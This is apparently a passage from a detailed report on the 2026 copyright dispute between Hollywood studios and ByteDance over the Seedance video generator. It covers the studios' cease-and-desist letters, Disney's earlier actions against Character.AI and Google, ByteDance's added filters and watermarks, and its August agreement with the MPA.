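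Paramount's letter would help it reach the higher maximum for any SpongeBob clips that ByteDance kept producing after 14 February 2026, but it is weak evidence of ByteDance's state of mind before that date. ByteDance could also point to its safeguards, or argue that it honestly believed its training was fair use. That argument would be more credible while judges still disagree about whether such training is fair use.

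The letter would matter most if a court found that ByteDance had made the copies itself, because ByteDance's knowledge of the infringement could then raise the maximum damages fivefold. If a court found that only users had made the copies, that knowledge would not be enough for contributory liability after the Cox ruling, and there might be no damages to increase.

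## Why did the studios send letters, and who joined them?

Disney had already used letters successfully against two other companies. In the five months before it wrote to ByteDance, it complained to Character.AI and Google about their use of its characters, and both soon removed material. A lawsuit over the February clips would have been slow and uncertain, so a letter was the natural first step. Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent their own letters within a week of Disney's, and then the MPA wrote on behalf of all its members.

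### Disney's letters to Character.AI and Google

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters created by other users. Disney sent the company a cease-and-desist letter on 18 September 2025, according to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025). Disney complained that the service was full of chatbots impersonating characters from its Pixar, *Star Wars* and Marvel films.

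Axios reported that Disney was worried about more than money. Disney cited a report by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, that found chatbots on the service had engaged in sexual grooming and emotional manipulation in conversations with accounts registered to children. Disney also alleged copyright and trademark infringement, and complained that people would wrongly think it had licensed the chatbots.

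In its letter, Disney demanded written confirmation that Character.AI would stop. The company had removed the characters by 30 September. A spokesperson pointed out that users had created them, but accepted that rights holders decide how people may interact with their characters. The company also said it wanted to help rights holders bring characters to its platform and make money from them.

Disney wrote to Google in December 2025 through David Singer, the lawyer who later wrote to ByteDance. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reports that the letter covered the video generator Veo, the image generators Imagen and Nano Banana, the chatbot Gemini, and YouTube. Singer demanded that Google prevent further infringing outputs, identify the Disney works it had used for training, and stop using them.

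Within days, Google removed dozens of AI-made videos from YouTube, according to Engadget's *Google pulls AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube*. TechRadar later found that Gemini and Nano Banana refused requests for Disney characters they had previously drawn, with a message citing "concerns from third-party content providers".

These changes dealt only with outputs. None of these reports mentions Google listing the works it had trained on or retraining its models. The blocks may also be incomplete. TechRadar warned that few such filters stop everything, and in March 2026 Google's models still drew some of the protected subjects that Hoag and colleagues requested, though not necessarily Disney's.

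Disney said it had raised its concerns with Google for months before sending the letter, and that the infringement had only increased. If that is right, Google did more in a few days after the letter than in months of talks. The timing suggests that the letter or the publicity around it prompted Google to act, but Google may already have been working on the filters.

### The licence to OpenAI

On 11 December 2025, in the same week as the Google letter, Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, would be able to make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* characters, and Disney+ would stream some of the videos. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

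The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters, but not real people's faces or voices. It included Darth Vader, who was also one of the examples in Disney's letter to ByteDance two months later, so Disney can't have objected to AI-made videos of him as such.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Roytburg (2025) in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood* that AI companies could either filter prompts and outputs aggressively to keep Darth Vader out or pay for permission to show him. Sag thought AI companies had a very strong fair use case for training, and that OpenAI was buying the right to produce outputs that would otherwise infringe.

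OpenAI was to pay Disney for the licence in warrants rather than cash, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Warrants give their holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. The only large sum of cash in the announcement would have gone from Disney to OpenAI. Disney would have profited from the licence mainly if OpenAI's shares rose in value.

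The deal collapsed in March 2026. On the evening of 23 March, teams from the two companies were working on a Sora project. Half an hour after their meeting, Disney's team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to a source in a Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026). OpenAI announced the closure the next day. Other sources told Reuters that the investment had never closed and no money had changed hands. Disney told TheWrap that it respected the decision and would keep working with AI platforms that "respect IP and the rights of creators".

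This weakens one of the studios' better arguments against fair use, which is that Seedance competes with an existing market for licensed AI videos. The agreement still shows that a leading AI company wanted Disney's characters and accepted conditions to get them. But it never produced a sale, and on Sag's reading it provides no evidence of the price of a licence for training.

When Disney wrote to ByteDance in February, however, its deal with OpenAI was still in place. *Bob Iger says Disney's $1 billion deal with OpenAI is an 'opportunity'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that OpenAI was to have exclusive use of the characters for part of the three years. That exclusivity would be worth less if Seedance offered the same characters without permission. Disney probably had this in mind, although the published passages of its letter do not mention OpenAI.

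### What Disney could gain from a letter

Disney has not publicly explained why it wrote to ByteDance before suing, but the most obvious possible reason is speed. It could send a letter the day after the official launch, while the clips were still spreading, and Character.AI and Google had both acted within about two weeks of receiving earlier letters from Disney.

The letter also took little work, especially for Disney, which had written several like it. Disney had accused Character.AI of trying to "hijack" its characters, and Singer used the same verb about ByteDance. Disney's lawyers already had their arguments and mainly needed to collect new examples.

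Formal notice was more useful to the studios in February, before the Cox ruling, because they could then expect their letters to support a contributory infringement claim as well as higher damages for wilful infringement.

A letter also leaves the two sides free to negotiate a licence. Character.AI responded by offering to work together, and Disney's deal with OpenAI had shown that it would license its characters on terms it liked. No published evidence shows that Disney offered ByteDance such a deal, and it may only have wanted the videos to stop.

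Publicity probably helped too. Axios obtained copies of Disney's letters to Character.AI and ByteDance, and Variety and Deadline saw the one to Google. None of the outlets disclosed who supplied them. The coverage turned Disney's private demands into public accusations, which put more pressure on the recipients and showed other studios what Disney was arguing.

A cease-and-desist letter works only if the recipient cares about the consequences. Google and Character.AI are US companies that Disney could easily sue. MiniMax, a Chinese company, carried on after the studios wrote to it, and they sued. ByteDance is also Chinese, but it had far more business outside China to protect.

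These reasons fit Disney better than Paramount, because coverage of the dispute describes no earlier letters from Paramount to AI companies. Paramount may just have followed Disney's lead.

### How the protest spread

The Motion Picture Association (2026) protested first, in a statement dated 12 February, the day of the official launch. Ortutay, writing the following Monday, placed the statement on "Tuesday", but Robinson had not yet posted the Cruise–Pitt fight on Tuesday 10 February. Tuesday 17 February is too late, because *MPA's Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026) quoted the statement on the 13th.

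In the statement, MPA head Charles Rivkin told ByteDance to stop infringing at once and said that copyright law "underpins millions of American jobs". The next day, the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America, urged the authorities to use every legal tool against what it called "wholesale theft", according to Axios.

Three more studios sent letters after Disney and Paramount had sent theirs and ByteDance had promised stronger safeguards. The MPA followed with its own letter on Friday 20 February. The table shows what the press has reported about these four later letters.

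| | Warner Bros. Discovery | Netflix | Sony Pictures | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 February | 17 February | 18 February | 20 February |
| Works or characters reported | Superman, Batman, *Game of Thrones* | *Stranger Things*, *Squid Game*, *Bridgerton*, *KPop Demon Hunters* | *Breaking Bad*, the *Spider-Verse* films | Shrek, SpongeBob, Darth Vader, Deadpool |
| Going to court | Hoped to settle as businesses | Threatened "immediate litigation" | No direct threat reported | No direct threat reported |
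| Deadline | None reported | Three business days | None reported | 27 February |

Axios reports that the MPA had never before sent a cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company. When Sora alarmed Hollywood in 2025, the association went no further than criticising OpenAI publicly. OpenAI then changed its copyright controls, whereas ByteDance had so far announced only that it was working on safeguards. This difference may explain why the MPA treated ByteDance more harshly, though the number of studios already complaining probably mattered as well.

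Five studios had now sent their own letters. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) counts six but doesn't list them. The Motion Picture Association (MPA) also wrote on behalf of its two other members, Universal and Amazon's film and streaming business. Shrek, one of the characters The Next Web says the MPA cited, belongs to Universal. Universal was already suing Midjourney and MiniMax alongside Disney, so the lack of a reported letter of its own is little evidence that it was indifferent.

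### Whom the later letters blamed

Disney and Paramount sent their letters before ByteDance promised to prevent unauthorised use "by users". Later letters could respond to that wording, and Warner Bros. did so most directly. Wayne Smith, a senior lawyer at the studio, wrote that users were not "at the root cause of the infringement" and were "merely building on" what ByteDance had already done. He called the presence of Warner's characters in Seedance "a deliberate design choice", according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Condemns ByteDance AI Videos of DC Superheroes, ‘Game of Thrones’*.

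Smith also made the dispute personal, reminding John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, that Rogovin had spent years at Warner protecting the same properties. Yet Smith was the most conciliatory of the three later studio lawyers, calling ByteDance's promise "a promising indication" that the companies could settle the matter between themselves. The outcome was close to what he hoped for, since ByteDance signed its agreement with the MPA in August (Knapp, 2026, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*).

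Smith asked why ByteDance had not launched with safeguards that it could add "so quickly and easily". The question was fair, although ByteDance had so far only promised to add them.

Netflix was the first studio to threaten a lawsuit directly, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Slams ByteDance’s Seedance 2.0 as a ‘High-Speed Piracy Engine’*. Mindy LeMoine, Netflix's director of litigation, told ByteDance to stop generating Netflix's works, remove infringing clips, identify every infringement and cut off access through third parties. A detailed list might have shown Netflix which prompts and uploads were used to make the clips. Alto, citing Deadline, reports that LeMoine also rejected any fair use defence because ByteDance was building "a competing commercial product".

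Her most useful allegation was that ByteDance had promoted *Bridgerton*-style videos with the show's hashtag on official accounts, including that of BytePlus, its business for corporate customers abroad. Such posts could help the studios meet the Cox test and are better evidence of encouragement than anything in ByteDance's technical paper. They are still weaker than the evidence in the MiniMax case, and TheWrap does not reproduce the posts or report how many there were.

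Sony's general counsel, Jill Ratner, argued that ByteDance had infringed wilfully because it released Seedance with no observable copyright safeguards. LatestLY, drawing on Variety, reports that she demanded that ByteDance remove *Breaking Bad* and the *Spider-Verse* films from the training data. She also rejected "delayed or half-baked measures", according to TheWrap's *Sony Joins Hollywood’s Cease-and-Desist Barrage Against ByteDance*.

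Ratner described the clips as "reportedly generated" by Seedance, and the MPA wrote of videos "publicly attributed" to the model. Neither could be certain where a clip on social media had come from, but their cautious wording about the clips did not soften their accusations against ByteDance.

The MPA called the infringement "a feature, not a bug". Davies reports in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'* that the MPA argued ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works, released it without safeguards and, "by its own conduct", reproduced and distributed infringing material. This claim of direct infringement became more important after the Cox ruling a month later.

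The MPA overstated its case when it called training on its members' works "a necessary first step" towards infringing output, because a model can also copy Shrek from a still that a user uploads.

The association wanted "far more than general statements" and asked ByteDance to confirm in writing, by 27 February, the specific steps it had taken. Netflix's deadline had passed by then, and on 6 March the European Commission IP Helpdesk knew of no notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0. Netflix may have received a satisfactory answer in private, or it may have decided that threatening to sue was more useful than suing.

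### Can a studio object to AI while selling to it?

Critics can point out that Disney objected to ByteDance's use of Darth Vader while it was licensing him to OpenAI. The comparison is more awkward because OpenAI had behaved similarly. When it launched the second version of Sora in September 2025, it let users make videos of copyrighted characters unless the owners opted out. Disney announced its deal with OpenAI less than three months later. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026) reports Warner's complaint that AI companies infringe first to attract attention and add safeguards once they receive legal letters, and adds that OpenAI had used the same tactic more than once.

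Disney argues that consent and payment separate the uses it accepts from those it opposes. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, said the technology was coming regardless and that Disney would "rather participate" than watch it disrupt the business. Copyright law lets owners license their work to one company and refuse another. For example, a novelist who sells the film rights to one producer can still stop another from filming the book.

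The evidence that Disney wanted its consent to be required is stronger than the evidence that it wanted payment. In its licence with OpenAI, Disney chose the characters, kept actors' faces and voices out, and obtained promises about controls on harmful videos. Its letter to Character.AI suggests that it valued such control for its own sake, since no fee would have made up for chatbots grooming children under its characters' names. The payment would have depended on the value of OpenAI's shares, and it never went through.

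The Writers Guild of America protested that Disney's deal with OpenAI appeared to sanction the theft of its members' work. Writers who create a character for a studio usually don't own the copyright, so Disney could license their characters to OpenAI or refuse ByteDance without their consent.

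## What did ByteDance change after the letters?

ByteDance added copyright filters to Seedance in China within about a month of the letters and reportedly paused the worldwide launch. It then released the model abroad through its video editor CapCut, with safeguards against copying characters and real people. US users gained official access on 7 April 2026. In August, the company signed its agreement with the MPA. It has not announced any change to its training data.

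### Filters in China and a delayed launch

ByteDance kept the Chinese service open but began refusing some requests there. *Copyright trouble*, an article on the German technology site heise online, reports that the new filters worked poorly and that more and more paying users complained about refusals of prompts unrelated to copyrighted works. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how many prompts the filters refused by mistake.

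Even a fairly accurate filter can refuse mostly harmless requests. If 100 out of 10,000 prompts ask for a protected character, a filter that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly refuses 5 percent of the rest will block 95 infringing requests and 495 harmless ones, so more than four in five refusals are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever most requests are harmless. A company with paying customers will be tempted to loosen such a filter, which lets more protected characters through.

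ByteDance had planned to launch Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, with an app for people outside China and an API that developers could use to build the model into their own products. On 14 March, The Information, a US technology publication, reported that the company had suspended the launch because of copyright disputes with studios and streaming platforms. The report cited two people with direct knowledge of the situation. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026), ByteDance's lawyers were looking for legal problems to resolve while its engineers added safeguards. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to its questions.

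This is the best evidence that the letters affected ByteDance's plans, because the two sources gave the disputes as the reason for the delay. But the sources were anonymous and blamed a string of disputes. At least five studios and the MPA had written to ByteDance by then, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was due to Disney or Paramount.

### The senators' letter

On 16 March the US senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, wrote to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo. In the letter, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), they called the company's pledges to strengthen its safeguards "a delay tactic". They told it to shut Seedance down immediately and to "excise unlicensed intellectual property from its data holdings".

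The senators had some reason for distrust, because a month after its promise ByteDance was still running the service in China and had not publicly explained what it had changed. But if the company only wanted to keep profiting while it stalled, it had little reason to postpone a worldwide launch. The senators didn't mention the reported suspension, and they accused ByteDance of introducing Seedance into American markets, which it had not officially done.

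They also claimed that ByteDance had released the model "without any effort to obtain licenses for training materials". They offered no evidence, and ByteDance had written in 2025 that its first Seedance model drew partly on licensed collections.

The senators' most interesting example was a post comparing a shot from the racing film *F1* with a near-exact copy made with Seedance, supposedly for nine cents. The match would be good evidence that ByteDance trained the model on the film or its trailer, but only if the poster hadn't uploaded the original shot as a reference, which the senators didn't specify.

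The letter had no legal force. Blackburn chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which can hold hearings but can't order a company to withdraw a product. ByteDance kept Seedance running and released it in the United States three weeks later.

### The release outside China

CapCut released the model to paying users in stages. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) lists Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam as the first countries. On 25 March, CapCut was already adding countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East. The model reached parts of Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April.

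The delay was short. Some foreign customers got the model about ten days after the original target date, and Americans got it about three weeks after it. If the letters caused the delay, they cost ByteDance a few weeks of foreign sales.

The Next Web took the absence of the United States and India from the first list as a sign of caution, calling them ByteDance's two most complex regulatory markets. That is plausible, but CapCut did not explain the rollout order, and companies often release expensive AI models gradually to avoid overloading their computers.

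When ByteDance launched Seedance in the United States, it largely gave up the argument that US copyright law doesn't apply to Seedance's outputs, at least for clips that Americans have made with CapCut since 7 April.

ByteDance evidently thought the risk acceptable. Its new safeguards may have persuaded it, but the market and the law had also changed. On 24 March, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, a major competitor. The next day, the Supreme Court's decision in the Cox case made it harder to hold a company liable for its users' infringement. No published source connects either event to the date of the US launch.

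### How the safeguards work

CapCut says its safety and intellectual property teams tested the model with an outside red-teaming firm, which tries to make a system break its own rules. CapCut hasn't named the firm or published the results.

The simplest safeguard prevents users from making videos from pictures or footage that contain real faces. Software looks for a face in the upload and estimates whether it belongs to a real person or a drawing. It doesn't need to identify the person, so the rule protects private people as well as film stars. The rule also stops people from animating photographs of themselves. The face check doesn't apply when someone types an actor's name without uploading anything, so CapCut has to rely on its other filters for that. The company described the block as a restriction for the "initial rollout", which suggests it may be temporary.

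Characters are harder to block because the software has to recognise each one. CapCut says it blocks prompts and source material that break its rules and reviews generated content before users see it. A request for SpongeBob could therefore fail if the user types his name or uploads his picture, or if the finished video contains him.

The check on the finished video matters most because a model can produce a character that the user only described, as Hoag and colleagues found with other companies' image models. An automatic reviewer also makes mistakes, and making it stricter or looser would only replace one kind of error with another.

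These filters probably protect famous characters best, because ByteDance needs a name, picture or other example of a character before it can search for that character. It surely has these for Darth Vader, but it may have none for a creature from a self-published comic. Software that measures resemblance also can't determine whether a video is a lawful parody or whether its maker has a licence.

CapCut's other measures help people identify and trace finished clips. A visible watermark labels the video as AI-generated, though cropping can remove it. CapCut also attaches Content Credentials, a signed record based on the C2PA industry standard. Compatible software can read the record to see how the clip was made and check the signature for signs of tampering. Many websites discard this kind of data when they process an upload, so a clip without credentials may still come from Seedance.

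An invisible watermark is more durable because it is part of the picture. Software changes the video slightly, in a pattern that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. CapCut says this will help it identify clips made with the model even after people have altered them or shared them elsewhere. That would have been useful in February, when Sony and the MPA had to write about clips "reportedly" or "publicly" attributed to Seedance. But CapCut gives no detection rate and hasn't announced that studios may use the detector themselves. If CapCut identifies a clip on X, ByteDance could suspend the CapCut account that made it, but X would have to take the clip down.

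CapCut also promises to monitor for violations, let people report them in the app, and work directly with rightsholders. An independent illustrator who can't pay people to search for copies, as Disney can, may never find out that there is one to report.

There is little public evidence on how well these changes work. The Next Web reported on 31 March that, according to tests documented by "industry observers", users could still produce characters that evoked a real person or a protected figure without exactly reproducing them. It didn't name the testers or give the number of attempts. Some of those results might be lawful, since copyright doesn't protect the general idea of a masked hero. The report gives reason to doubt that the filters stop everything, but it can't show how often they fail.

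The model is also available outside CapCut. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists ByteDance's own services for developers and outside companies such as Higgsfield, which charged $0.30 per second of video. It was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards applied to videos made through these outside companies. If they did not, a user whom CapCut had refused could pay another service to make the video, which is presumably why Netflix had asked ByteDance to cut off third-party access.

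Not all of these measures can be credited to the studios. CapCut says it already had the visible watermarks and Content Credentials. The Next Web points out that the European Union's rules on marking AI-generated material, due to take effect in August 2026, gave ByteDance another reason to use them. The block on real faces resembles the one ByteDance introduced on 9 February, after a Chinese video maker complained and before either studio wrote.

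The character filter is the change most likely to have resulted from the letters. It addresses the studios' main complaint about outputs, and within two days of Paramount's letter ByteDance promised stronger protection for intellectual property. ByteDance might have added such a filter anyway before selling the model abroad, since OpenAI had already faced the same complaint over Sora, but the letters gave it a much more urgent reason.

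### Seedance 2.5

ByteDance made its video generator more capable after the letters. Seedance 2.5, which CapCut announced on 31 July, makes clips of up to 30 seconds, twice the previous limit. According to CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5 and Dola Seedream 5.0* (2026), users can attach up to 50 references to a clip and edit a particular character or moment in a video. Checks on uploads are now more important because users have more ways to supply protected material. A longer clip can also follow a film scene more closely.

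CapCut said it would release Seedance 2.5 to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America, but did not list the United States. A later CapCut page, *Seedance 2.5 for Filmmaker Content*, describes the launch as global but lists the same four regions. American CapCut users had official access to Seedance 2.0 from April, but neither page gives a US release date for version 2.5.

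Fear of a studio lawsuit is a possible but weak explanation for the omission. On the same day, CapCut made the new image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro, available to paying US users, even though Paramount had also complained about Seedream.

ByteDance said its newer models had stronger protections for intellectual property, according to Business Standard. CapCut's public descriptions don't show what became stronger. In both the spring and July, CapCut described technologies "designed to block the unauthorized generation of intellectual property", supported by monitoring, in-app reporting and work with rightsholders. In its July announcement, CapCut didn't mention the block on uploads with real faces, but promised to act against the "unauthorized use of likeness". It may have replaced the complete block with a rule that depends on permission, or it may just have written a shorter list.

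### The agreement with the MPA

On Monday 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that sets out what the two sides intend to do. Many such agreements are not legally binding, and neither side has disclosed whether this one is.

Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) gives the fullest account of ByteDance's agreement with the Motion Picture Association (MPA). The agreement covers ByteDance's video and image models, including Seedance and Seedream, on TikTok, CapCut and the AI generation platform Dreamina, "among others". It also covers the models on TikTok's US joint venture, in which ByteDance has a minority stake. The announcement doesn't name Jimeng, Doubao or Jianying, the Chinese services where people first used Seedance 2.0. They may be among the "others", and the MPA said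 the two sides would protect creative work "in markets worldwide".

MPA head Charles Rivkin, who had complained in February that Seedance lacked "meaningful safeguards", now praised "constructive engagement with ByteDance to implement meaningful guardrails". John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, thanked the MPA "and its members" and called the agreement "an important framework for continued collaboration", but neither he nor Rivkin named any specific guardrails.

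The table shows what is publicly known about the terms that would matter most to a studio.

| Term | What the public knows |
|---|---|
| Safeguards | The two sides will maintain and strengthen them; no details |
| Payment to the studios | None announced |
| Licence for films or characters | None announced |
| Release of past legal claims | None announced |
| Training data | No commitment announced |
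| Audits, deadlines or penalties | None announced |

The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* states that the agreement is not a licensing deal and calls it "a truce, not a settlement". Neither side's statement mentions permission to use any film. Some coverage made the agreement sound like a licence. Knapp described it as a framework for how the models "can pull from existing film and TV properties", but added that specific details were not readily available.

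News reports also differ on whether ByteDance added safeguards because of the agreement or had already added them. The August agreement apparently recorded work that ByteDance had largely done and committed the two sides to continue it. According to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, the protections were reportedly already in the models ByteDance released in July, and the MPA said the agreement "formalizes meaningful progress in recent months". The headline of TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) can suggest instead that the agreement prompted the safeguards.

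The MPA's pressure seems to have influenced that work. Piracy Monitor reports that talks began shortly after the association sent its February letter, and TechNode reports that the MPA claims ByteDance took its feedback and added guardrails. Both sides had reason to describe their talks as a success, but their accounts fit the order of events. The agreement is harder to trace to Disney's and Paramount's own letters. Those letters started the series of complaints that the MPA joined a week later, but the MPA had already protested on 12 February, before either studio wrote.

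### A real gain or a weak one?

The agreement gives the studios safeguards that they would have struggled to win quickly in court. About six months after the first letters, ByteDance agreed to maintain them. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued MiniMax in September 2025, and eight months later they had won only the right to continue the case. A filter also stops a copy before anyone sees it, while damages would only compensate the studios years later.

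The filter could also apply in countries where a US judgment would be hard to use. A US court might refuse to apply American copyright law to a clip made and watched in Brazil, but ByteDance can run the same filter there as in California. As far as anyone knows, the studios gained all this without giving up their right to sue or licensing any characters.

Rival companies may face pressure to do the same. The Next Web notes that ByteDance is one of the first major AI video developers to reach a formal understanding with Hollywood instead of fighting it in court. The MPA can now ask other developers why they can't accept the same terms.

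The first objection to the agreement is its secrecy. In February the MPA told ByteDance that general statements were not enough, and the European Commission IP Helpdesk described the MPA as asking for verifiable measures. Six months later, the public has again received general statements. The MPA may have seen detailed commitments and test results in private, but outsiders can't check whether ByteDance keeps its promises. The Next Web warns that ByteDance could quietly loosen safeguards that nobody outside can assess.

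ByteDance would have a commercial reason to loosen its filters if they kept refusing harmless requests, as they reportedly did in China. Without a known penalty, the main deterrent is that the studios could complain again or sue.

The agreement also appears not to resolve the complaint about training, since filters deal only with outputs. As The Next Web argues, even a perfect filter would leave open whether ByteDance needed permission for the training. But its claim that filters are the easy part underestimates how hard it is to recognise thousands of characters without also refusing requests for other characters.

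Services run by other companies are another possible gap. Two days after the announcement, the video company DomoAI (2026) said it had launched Seedance 2.5 in its own product, where users could supply up to 30 images and 10 video clips. ByteDance's model was therefore reaching users through a company the announcement doesn't name, though DomoAI may have had safeguards and the agreement may have covered it.

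Rights holders outside the MPA may benefit less. The association represents large film companies, so it has little reason to negotiate for Nintendo, the publishers of Japanese comics or independent artists. Actors may also benefit less, because the MPA can't give or refuse consent for the use of their faces.

I think the agreement is a real but modest gain for the studios on outputs. They obtained a standing promise about filters and a way to raise problems with ByteDance, and they apparently gave up little in return. The agreement's value still depends on how well the filters work, and ByteDance has published no figures on that.

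### Where Disney's and Paramount's claims stand

As of early December 2026, neither Disney nor Paramount is publicly known to have sued ByteDance over Seedance or Seedream, withdrawn its letter, or signed its own deal with the company.

The absence of a reported lawsuit is fairly good evidence that none was filed, because US court complaints are normally public and a case between companies of this size would attract wide coverage. The trade press has closely followed smaller cases, and MediaPost reported in October that ByteDance must face the suit by YouTube creators. A withdrawal or a licence is easier to keep private, so the lack of news about those is weaker evidence.

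Disney is still willing to sue AI companies. Law360 reported that in August, the month of the MPA agreement, Disney was fighting Midjourney's attempt to narrow the studios' case. It probably had less reason to sue ByteDance, which had responded to the complaints by adding filters and holding talks. The obstacles to a case over the February clips may also have influenced Disney's decision, but it has not publicly explained its choice.

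The MPA's agreement does not by itself settle the studios' claims. Disney owns the copyright in Grogu and Paramount owns it in SpongeBob, and a trade association normally can't give up its members' rights without their authority. The two studios may have privately agreed not to sue while ByteDance keeps its promises, as is common in such disputes, but nobody has reported that they did.

Disney and Paramount also have until at least early 2029 to sue over the first clips, unless they have privately agreed otherwise. A US copyright owner generally has three years to sue over an infringement, and each new infringement has its own deadline.
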